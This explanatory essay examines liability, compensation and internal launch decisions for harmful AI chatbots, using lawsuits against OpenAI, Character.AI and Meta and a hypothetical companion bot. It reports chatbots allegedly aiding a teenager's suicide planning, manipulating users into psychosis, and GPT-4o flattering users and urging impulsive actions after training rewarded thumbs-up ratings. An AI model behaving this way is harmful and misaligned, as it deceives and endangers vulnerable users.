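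The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, injured people generally can't pursue the buyer for what happened under the old owner, and have to share whatever remains in the old company. Defenders of this rule usually argue that buyers would bid less if they inherited the lawsuits, leaving less for every creditor. That is probably true, but the rule also lets the buyer take over the characters and their adult users without the liability for past injuries.

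The sale includes users' conversations, and 42 state attorneys general have objected. The company says that no accounts of users under 18, or their data, will go to the buyer, but it can exclude only the minors it knows about. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a court notice in which the states counted 21.6 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18, and argued that the company had probably classified many other minors as adults. If a child lied about his age, his private conversations could be sold to help pay other creditors while his own claim goes unpaid.

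### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their sixteen-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened.

In its reply in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had had suicidal thoughts before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited bypassing safeguards.

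To answer the first argument, the family has to show what would have happened to one boy without the product, and they have no comparison group. The argument based on the terms seems weaker. If a company expects teenagers to ignore a rule, as Fernway's product team does, the rule is a poor reason to make a teenager's family bear the loss.

A San Francisco court now handles many of the private suits together, as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Coordination spares the lawyers from gathering the same evidence dozens of times, but each family keeps its own case and must prove its own injury. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, expects three suits from October to join. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His family alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into conversations that convinced him life was suffering, and says he had no history of mental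 health problems. If he had none, OpenAI can't reuse the first argument it made against the Raines. The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, survived. They allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic.

States are suing too. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count thirteen complaints against the company on 13 and 14 October, eight of them from the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. With Florida's suit from June, nine state courts will consider many of the same questions and may answer them differently.

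The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. They cite examples in which ChatGPT allegedly assisted violence, failed to discourage suicide, gave dangerous medical advice or encouraged delusions. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa has added a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

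A state may find a deception case easier to win than a family would, because the state generally has to show that the company's statements about safety were misleading but doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

These claims are all still allegations, and any payment would take a long time. Garcia waited seven months for a ruling on whether her case could go ahead and more than fourteen months for a settlement in principle. At that pace, the families who sued in October would get a first ruling in May 2027 and a settlement, if there is one, around the end of that year.

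### Where the states' money goes

States that sue under consumer protection laws can usually seek civil penalties and court orders requiring changes to the product. Sometimes they also seek restitution, which is money to compensate consumers for their losses. Penalties normally go to the state treasury or to a fund the legislature has chosen, as with California's penalties under Adam's Law.

Tobacco is the best-known precedent. In 1998, 46 states settled with the big cigarette companies for payments then estimated at $206 billion over 25 years. The states had sued largely over what smoking cost their public health programmes, and they could spend the money mostly as they chose. Smokers with lung cancer still had to sue separately for compensation.

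Meta's settlement with state attorneys general in August 2026, over harm to young people on its social networks, likewise left individuals to pursue their injury claims separately. More than 3,300 such suits against social media companies were on file in California that month, according to Free Press Journal's *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google & Snap Ahead Of October Trial* (2026). In October, Meta settled with a single plaintiff during jury selection (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), which it would probably not have needed to do if the states' settlement had already dealt with that person's injury. A fifteen-year-old girl whose case was also due for trial withdrew it in August, which presumably leaves her and her family with the whole loss. Her lawyer said she had chosen to move on with her life.

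A state can use a company's penalty payments to fund school counsellors or a crisis line, which may benefit injured families along with everyone else. But a family whose child died would then get the same as a family whose child never used the app. For deterrence, it matters much less who receives the money, as long as the company has to pay it. State penalties can therefore help to close the gap between the harm a company causes and what it pays, even if injured people remain uncompensated.

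### Why authors were easier to pay

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors. The judge had ruled that training an AI model on books was fair use, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. The settlement covers about 480,000 books at roughly $3,000 each before lawyers' fees, and the author and publisher often split the money. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

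The authors may well have suffered less than the Garcia or Raine families, but they were much easier to pay, partly because lawyers could identify the works by comparing the pirate libraries' catalogues with the copyright register. Any author could search the resulting list of titles. Nobody could draw up a similar list of people whom a chatbot has made more isolated or deluded.

American copyright law also lets a court award statutory damages for each registered work without proof of lost sales. The court normally chooses an amount between $750 and $30,000 per work, but can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 480,000 books, that comes to at least $360 million and in theory as much as $72 billion, so Anthropic had a strong reason to settle. Garcia, by contrast, would have had to prove that the app caused her son's death and then persuade a jury to set the damages.

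The authors could also sue as a class, with a few of them representing the rest, because Anthropic had done much the same thing to every book on the list. Injured users differ in age, medical history and what the chatbot wrote to them, and American courts rarely let such people sue as one class. In *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a large asbestos settlement partly because the people it covered had different exposures and illnesses. Unlike many chatbot users, the authors also had claims that didn't depend on terms of service that might have sent them to arbitration, and they were suing a company that, unlike Character Technologies, had the money to pay them.

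Some victims of AI products are closer to the authors' position than others. xAI could count the Grok images individually, and many appeared in reply to the post containing the original photo, which identifies the account that posted it. If a law set a minimum award for each non-consensual image, thousands of women could have claims worth bringing without proving how much the pictures harmed them. California applies the same idea on a small scale, with a minimum of $1,000 per violation for companion chatbots.

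Fixed sums may bear little relation to the loss. Under the authors' settlement, the payment for a forgotten textbook is about the same as for a bestseller. A fixed award for each image could overpay someone who never noticed the picture and underpay someone who lost her job over it. Such awards could also bankrupt a small company before most victims had filed claims.

### Costs that no claim covers

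Suppose the Fernway user who thinks his neighbour is plotting against him has a breakdown. He spends ten days in hospital, which costs Medicaid, the American public insurer for people on low incomes, $20,000. He loses $9,000 in wages. His sister takes six weeks of unpaid leave to look after him and loses $6,000. The total is $35,000, not counting the fear and distress.

If he never sues, Fernway pays nothing. Medicaid, his sister and he bear the whole loss between them.

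If he sues and settles for $15,000, his lawyer might take a third. Medicaid can claim back its spending from the part of the settlement that represents medical costs, so he will probably keep less than the remaining $10,000. His sister usually has no claim of her own. In some states he could include the value of her care in his claim, but the money would be his, and he would decide whether to give her any.

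When somebody dies, the law generally allows only close relatives, such as parents, spouses and children, to claim compensation. A brother who found the body, or a best friend who stops going to school, will usually get nothing.

Public services also bear costs that nobody bills to the company. Police officers may visit the neighbour twice, a crisis line may take the user's calls, and a school may bring in counsellors after a pupil's death. Each of these costs is too small to justify a lawsuit, and the services often don't know that a chatbot was involved. The neighbour pays for his own new lock and security camera.

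## Who decides inside the company, and what the decision rests on

Nobody will bill Fernway for the neighbour's lock or the sister's unpaid leave, so these costs affect the decision about Wren only if someone inside the company raises them and someone with power over the launch listens.

### Reconstructing a decision

An investigator can reconstruct a product safety decision by working backwards from the version that users received. This means finding out who proposed that version, who could have stopped it, what evidence they saw, and whose interests each of them was responsible for.

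The growth team, whose bonuses depend on subscriptions, proposed Wren's photo upload. The head of product had the power to stop it and saw results from a trial in which 5,000 subscribers enjoyed the feature. The lawyers were responsible for Fernway's legal exposure. A safety manager could comment on the proposal but not block it. Nobody was responsible for the people in the photographs, so everyone could have done their job well without considering the former girlfriend.

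Companies use "sign-off" both for the power to stop a launch and for a chance to comment on it. Asking whether someone with sign-off has ever blocked a launch, and what happened next, helps show which kind they have. The date of the evidence also matters, because a warning that arrived in May can't have informed a decision made in April.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of research into disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They argue that people in the organisations involved usually knew about the hazard beforehand, but that social, political and economic pressures kept the organisations from acting. Their recommendations include responsibilities that outsiders can trace and senior posts dedicated to safety.

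Outsiders usually have to rely on company post-mortems, interviews with staff, and messages disclosed in lawsuits, all of which have an obvious slant. A company under criticism writes its own post-mortem, a plaintiff quotes the worst messages, and former employees may remember their own warnings best.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The article mentions that when a user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea,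 ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

OpenAI did not intend to produce answers like this. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model shifts towards answers that score well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

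A modest change in weights can be enough. Suppose an honest answer about the café scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.75 to 0.54. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.60. (These scores are invented, and the balance tips when ratings count for a third.)

Before the launch, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence:

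| Evidence | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality, but not flattery specifically | Generally good |
| Safety tests, which could block a launch | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | High scores |
| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users preferred the update and were more likely to return daily |
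| Hands-on testing by staff experts | How the model felt to talk to | Some thought it seemed slightly off |

OpenAI had to choose between the quantitative results and the testers' impressions. It launched the model because users in the trial had liked it, and now says that was the wrong decision.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never reached the formal review. The difference matters because overriding a specific warning about sycophancy is a more serious failure than overriding a vague complaint about style.

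Neither account names the person who gave final approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. They also say that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team.

The user trial was poor evidence about people at higher risk. At the rate OpenAI later published, about 70 of every 100,000 users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, too few to change average ratings much. A user whose delusion the chatbot had just confirmed might well press thumbs-up. OpenAI also had reason to doubt that users' daily returns measured benefit. In its earlier study with the MIT Media Lab, which followed 981 people for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it, but either way more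 use didn't mean people were better off.

Kroll and colleagues describe a similar mistake in an American healthcare system that used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, although its developers had explicitly worried about bias.

Complaints about ChatGPT began almost immediately. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday, 27 April, and the next day began a full rollback to a version from late March, which Sam Altman also described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding by going back further. This choice preserved the gains for people who used ChatGPT for coding but left people prone to delusions with a model that was too ready to agree with them.

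The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The April update can't explain all of these cases, because it was live for only a few days. Adam Raine, for example, died two weeks before its release.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. These changes address most of what went wrong, but they don't specify who may block a launch, and the volunteers would all be users.

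The commercial pressure continued. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that they had lost a friend. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by year-end. When OpenAI set 13 February 2026 as the date for retiring GPT-4o, users protested again, partly because they found its successor cold, according to Fortune (2026).

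### Meta's rules on chatbots and children

More is known about who approved Meta's chatbot rules. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what Meta's chatbots could write. According to Global News, which carried the story as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but prohibited describing children under 13 in terms that indicated they were sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

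Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were mistakes that contradicted Meta's policies, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

Several departments approved the document, either because they failed to catch the examples as mistakes or because they accepted them, so the signatures show little about whether anyone had considered the children's interests. Reuters's list of approvers doesn't mention child-safety staff, although they may have belonged to the public policy department. The same document required the image generator to reject requests for Taylor Swift naked, and suggested a picture of her holding an enormous fish as one way to deflect a topless request. Whoever wrote it had evidently considered at least one non-user, a celebrity who could afford lawyers.

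In January 2026, a court made public internal messages that New Mexico had obtained in a lawsuit against Meta. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), another Reuters story, describes objections from before and around the chatbots' release in early 2024. Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, opposed letting adults create romantic characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed.

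The safety staff seem to have persuaded Mark Zuckerberg on that point. In February 2024, an employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance, and to keep "explicit" conversations away from at least younger teenagers. But according to a summary of a meeting that month, he wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed". In March, another employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, and that the AI leadership had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

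Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing, so these are other people's accounts of what he wanted. Meta accuses the state of cherry-picking, but the messages still suggest that safety staff could object to the product and could not stop it. A decision by Meta's leadership also didn't guarantee the result, since the Wall Street Journal found in April 2025 that the company's chatbots still included sexualised underage characters.

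Meta had also received warnings from outside the company, including a September 2023 letter from Senator Edward Markey to Zuckerberg about its chatbots. In a second letter, sent after the Reuters story, Markey's office complained that Meta had left the rules unchanged until they became public. Meta later blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm and romance with teenagers, The Decoder reported. In January 2026 it said it would stop teenagers from using its AI characters until a new version was ready, according to Newser's *Teens Can Say Goodbye to AI Characters on Meta* (2026). According to the California Attorney General, the states' settlement with Meta that August resolved a suit over features of Instagram and Facebook, so it is not a penalty for the chatbot rules.

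### When harm to other people counts as a company risk

A company listed on an American stock exchange has to tell investors about its material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. This standard is called financial materiality. Impact materiality covers how the company's activities affect other people, whether or not the effects cost the company money. Under double materiality, a company has to report both.

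Defenders of the financial standard argue that it eventually covers harm to others. Injured people sue, regulators impose fines and customers leave, so a large enough harm becomes a cost that investors care about. Managers then have a reason to track and reduce it, and no one has to decide which of a company's thousands of effects belong in its annual report.

The argument depends on victims being able to make the company pay. Suppose Wren causes $5 million of harm a year to women in photographs, and they recover 5% of it. Fernway then pays $250,000 a year, which an investor in a $200 million company could reasonably ignore.

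In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested the argument by comparing AI incidents with what companies had told investors. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Language models sorted both into the same 24 types of risk, and human coders checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event. Allmendinger and colleagues then checked whether either report mentioned the incident's type of risk.

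In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, mentioned that type of risk in its filings both before and after the incident. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, a type of risk that neither filing mentioned.

| Kind of incident | Incidents | Risk type never disclosed |
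|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 796 | 33% |
| Social system harms, such as disinformation and concentration of power | 169 | 98% |
| All matched incidents | 1,901 | 50% |

Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, compared with 2% of social system harms. Differences in how much each company discloses don't fully explain the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. In the shuffled data, companies had disclosed the risk beforehand for 29% of social system harms, compared with 1% in the real data.

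This is much the pattern we would expect if disclosure depended on who can make the company pay. A driver injured by a faulty system can sue, but few people can sue over a less reliable election. Fraud also fits, since companies never disclosed the risk type in 42% of fraud incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that scam victims usually bear the loss and that the law largely shields platforms from liability for other people's content.

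Half is a generous estimate of what the filings cover, because a filing only has to mention the same type of risk to count as a match. A general sentence about inaccurate AI output can count as disclosing a particular chatbot's failure. Almost half of the valid matches rest on such general sentences, and companies reported the actual incident in only 1.7% of cases.

The share of incidents whose risk type was never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and toxic content that harm groups of people, it fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. For social system harms it barely changed, at 96% since 2024. The theory that disclosure follows cost doesn't easily explain the drop for discrimination, which probably didn't become so much more expensive so suddenly. Companies may instead have added standard AI warnings after ChatGPT appeared.

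A company that doesn't disclose a risk hasn't necessarily hidden or ignored it. The company may leave out a harm because it is too small to matter to investors, and the study covers filings, not costs or internal discussions. The sample also excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies should report impacts as well as financial risks, or that public authorities should make the harms expensive enough to become financial risks. Fines would do more to change a company's incentives. Impact reporting would at least make companies record the harm, but they would still assess it themselves. The EU's sustainability reporting standards already use double materiality, but they have no topic specifically for AI.

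### Who can overrule management

A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive and stop a product launch. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. They may consider other people's interests, but generally as a way to serve the company's interests.

Those duties can still require directors to attend to safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Boeing's stockholders brought a similar case over the 737 MAX after two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Kroll and colleagues say business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the aircraft. The directors'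 insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case, and the money went to Boeing because the law treated the company as the injured party.

Sometimes a board has little practical power. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's operating company. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. If Fernway took this form, its directors would have to consider the former girlfriend's interests. But she couldn't sue them for failing to do so, since only stockholders with a large enough stake can enforce the duty.

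Both companies have added another body above the board:

| Body | Main power | For whom it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can choose a majority of the directors | Humanity's long-term benefit, through Anthropic's mission |
| OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | Appoints the operating company's directors and can remove them | Humanity, through OpenAI's mission |

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which should make it easier for them to resist commercial pressure. But they influence a launch mainly through the directors they choose, and a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

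OpenAI's arrangement dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for not opposing its restructuring. On safety and security questions, the operating company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would permit. The committee's chair may not sit on the operating company's board, and the Foundation had a year to appoint at least one more director who doesn't sit on both boards.

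This is a real veto, and formally a stronger one than most companies have, but it might not have stopped the April update. The update was one of five changes to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and OpenAI had expected it to be fairly subtle. Someone would have had to recognise flattery as a safety question and bring it to the committee within days. None of these bodies reserves a seat for parents, people with a history of psychosis, or victims of image abuse.

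Published safety frameworks don't settle who decides either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. The scores reflect what companies have written down, so a company's practices might be better than its score. These frameworks also deal with catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, so a company could follow one perfectly and still release an AI companion that harms teenagers.

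An ethics post doesn't usually carry a veto. Chloé Bakalar became OpenAI's AI ethics lead in August 2025 and left in July 2026, though the departure became public only in August. The Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* cites a person familiar with the role as saying that Bakalar was the company's only dedicated ethicist and had no replacement. Neither Bakalar nor OpenAI gave a reason for the departure, so it isn't evidence of a dispute over safety. OpenAI said that ethics doesn't belong to one person or team, and Bakalar had said much the same at a conference.

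Making everyone responsible has some merit, since a lone ethicist is easy to ignore, but it may then be impossible to find the person who should have spoken up for the people in the photographs. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI also reassigned the seven employees whose team had promoted the company's mission of benefiting humanity. In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety and research teams closer together, saying that safety work needed a more direct role in launch decisions, according to The Free Press Journal (2026). The reorganisation could matter more than the loss of an ethicist if it gave safety staff a veto. If it only brought them into meetings earlier, they would be in much the same position as the testers in April 2025.

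### What the law requires a company to assess or ask

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring the list of affected groups that Fernway's team drew up. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Their providers must assess "systemic risks" every year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment covers illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, gender-based violence, the protection of minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. It includes people who don't use the service, such as a woman whose photograph someone else has posted.

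The company must then reduce the risks, pay for an independent audit each year, and publish its reports. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Act's preamble encourages companies to involve representatives of affected groups, but the binding articles don't require their agreement or give them a vote. None of X's three reports mentioned Grok, which shows how badly self-assessment can go. Fernway, with 10 million users, is too small for these rules to apply.

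The EU AI Act separately requires some organisations to assess effects on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. The duty falls mainly on public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A welfare office that ranks benefit claims with AI would have to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, who will supervise the system, and how people can complain. It would also have to send the results to the regulator. Here too, the preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups, but the Act doesn't require it.

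This duty was due to start in August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed it to 2 December 2027. Even then, it wouldn't normally apply to Fernway, a private company offering a companion chatbot, which isn't among the uses that trigger the assessment.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) are the clearest about consulting the people affected. They apply to companies of every size. Each company should identify its actual and potential effects on human rights, act on what it finds, track the results and report on them. This process should include "meaningful consultation with potentially affected groups". A company that can't address every harm at once should start with the most severe, judged by how grave they are, how many people they reach and whether anyone can put them right. On that basis, sexual images that keep circulating would come well before a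 billing error that affects far more people.

The principles aren't legally binding, so a company that ignores them faces no penalty unless a law adopts the same standard. Fernway's hardest problem is that it can't know whose photograph the next user will upload. In such cases, where a company can't consult the people affected directly, the principles' commentary recommends consulting credible independent experts, including human rights defenders and others from civil society. Fernway could ask an organisation that helps victims of image abuse before it decides on the photo upload.

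## Choosing who speaks for an affected group

An organisation that helps victims of image abuse could tell Fernway a lot about the photo upload. But the former girlfriend has probably never heard of it and didn't choose it. Fernway may still be right to consult it, but should be able to explain why it chose this organisation and why outsiders should have a say at all.

### The all-affected principle

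Democratic theorists usually hold that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the idea's appeal to the intuition that people without a say are subject to forces they can hardly control.

The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle, taken literally, is circular. Suppose a committee of subscribers votes on Wren's photo upload. The former girlfriend is affected only if the committee approves it, so nobody knows whether she should have had a vote until the vote is over. Who is affected also depends on the agenda. She has no stake in a meeting about the subscription price, but she would have one if someone had put image safeguards on the agenda instead.

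Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect, which he accepts means nearly everybody. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011) concludes that ideally everyone in the world would vote on everything. Goodin thinks including too many people does little harm, since people with no interest in a question would vote at random and so make no difference to the result.

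Fernway can't poll everyone in the world about a photo button. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* makes the related criticism that although Goodin's reading of the principle is the only coherent one, it can't limit who gets to decide, which is what the principle was meant to do.

*Defining the demos* proposes limiting what a group may do to outsiders instead of widening the group. Any set of people could run their own affairs as long as they did not impose harmful externalities on others. Under this rule the former girlfriend wouldn't need a seat, because Fernway and its subscribers would have no right to make sexual images of her. The rule works well for such a clear wrong but less well for the neighbour, since almost any chatbot might occasionally feed someone's suspicions, and somebody still has to decide how much of that risk is acceptable.

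### Influence in proportion to stakes

Including everyone doesn't settle how much influence each person should have. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that power should be proportional to people's stakes in a decision. They argue that equal votes are disrespectful when stakes are very unequal, because people who hardly care can overrule people with a lot to lose. A stake here means an effect on how well someone's life goes, so strong feelings alone don't entitle anyone to more power.

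Fernway's earlier figures show how much difference this makes. Wren is worth $20 a year to each of a million subscribers and costs each of a hundred women the equivalent of $50,000.

| Voting rule | Subscribers' share of the vote | Women's share |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| Votes in proportion to gain or loss | 80% | 20% |
| The same, with strong priority for the worse off | 40% | 60% |

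Proportional votes give the women 2,000 times as much influence, but they still lose. The second row simply reproduces the finance team's sum.

The third row uses the voting weights from a theorem in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's article. If I(x) measures how well off a person is under option x, that person's weight in a choice between x and y is

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

where f is a concave function, meaning that a given gain counts for less the better off someone already is. If everyone votes according to their interests, weighted majority voting then ranks the options by the sum of f(I) over everybody. The table assumes that everyone starts at a level worth $60,000 a year, that the women fall to $10,000, and that f(I) = −1/I. With a milder function, such as the logarithm, the subscribers would still win.

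The choice of f therefore decides the outcome, and somebody has to choose it and measure the stakes before anyone votes. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) argues that a vote's weight should depend only on how much the decision affects the voter's interests, which would apparently rule out the extra priority in the third row. Fernway won't hold a weighted vote, so the principle is more useful for checking who sits on a committee. If nine of its ten members speak for people with $20 at stake, that makeup needs a justification.

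### The case for leaving it to elected institutions

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls for more people to take part directly in more AI decisions. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* he argues, among other things, that such participation answers no real demand for legitimacy, overlaps with existing institutions, and uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustice. He would rather make existing government bodies more democratic.

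Wider participation could give the most influence to people with free time. If Fernway holds six evening meetings about Wren, a retired enthusiast can attend all of them. The woman who took six weeks of unpaid leave to look after her brother probably can't. A legislature at least pays its members, holds hearings in public and is accountable to all voters, including those who never go to meetings.

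Advocates of participation reply that AI is changing public services and workplaces on a scale that needs a mandate from the people living through it (Tech Policy Press, *The Participatory Turn*). In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight "traps", sceptical arguments that seem plausible but rest on misconceptions.

Whether elections make participation redundant depends on the decision. A legislature has a much better claim than any Fernway committee to set a minimum age or create a right to sue. But no legislature will vote on whether Wren may ask a lonely user to stay a little longer, so if Fernway consults nobody, its product team will decide alone. Elections also leave out some people the product can reach, such as children and people in other countries.

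A third option is to rely on intermediaries with a recognised role. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare. The study's eight participants came from the city's staff, civil society organisations and the offices of municipal ombudsmen, who mediate between residents and the city. They identified hazards that the city's public register of algorithms didn't reveal, including people being unable to contest wrong decisions. No welfare applicants took part. But Dutch municipal ombudsmen are appointed by the city council, report to it, and can conduct investigations that the city must cooperate with. The civil society groups lack this authority and have to rely on publicity and pressure.

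### Six candidates and four tests

Fernway has roughly six kinds of people to choose from.

| Who speaks | What they know | Who authorised them | Whom they answer to | How they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who have suffered the harm | How it happened and what might have stopped it | Usually nobody | Themselves, or a support group | Those able to speak may differ from those who can't |
| Relatives | One person's life in detail | Family ties, and the law for a child | The person, and sometimes a court | Their interests can conflict with the person's |
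| Clinicians and other experts | Patterns across many cases | A professional body, or the company that hired them | The same | They miss people who never seek help |
| Advocacy organisations | The law, the politics and many cases | Members, donors or a board | The same | They may trade away what affected people most want |
| A random sample of the public | Everyday experience, plus what they learn | A lottery | Usually nobody | Small groups may be missing |
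| Elected officials | Constituents' complaints and how laws work | Voters | Voters | Rare harms seldom decide elections |

Goodin says that a guardian must know the person's real interests and be willing to act on them even when the guardian's own interests differ. Relatives seem the natural choice for children, but they may not meet both conditions. Sewell Setzer's parents were willing, and even took him to a therapist, but they didn't know what part the app played in his life. A parent who does know about Wren might ask to read every conversation, and a gay teenager who hasn't come out to his family could reasonably object.

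Random selection makes it hard for a company to fill a panel with sympathetic members, but it is a poor way to find people at high risk. OpenAI reported that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. At that rate, about 86% of random panels of 100 users would include no such person. Choosing some members deliberately would fix this, but the panel would no longer be purely random.

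Four tests make the candidates easier to compare:

- **Exposure:** Can the decision harm the speaker, or has the product already done so?
- **Authorisation:** Did the affected people, or someone entitled to act for them, choose the speaker?
- **Accountability:** Can affected people replace the speaker, or at least demand an explanation?
- **Independence:** Could the speaker oppose the company without losing money, access or a job?

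Few people pass all four tests. A woman whose photograph Wren has altered passes the first and probably the last, but other victims didn't choose her to speak for them. An elected official does better on authorisation and accountability. Fernway can use several speakers who make up for each other's gaps, as long as it records what each one lacks. A clinician on Fernway's payroll can explain how delusions develop, but shouldn't be the only person arguing against the launch.

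### The OpenAI and Common Sense Media ballot measure

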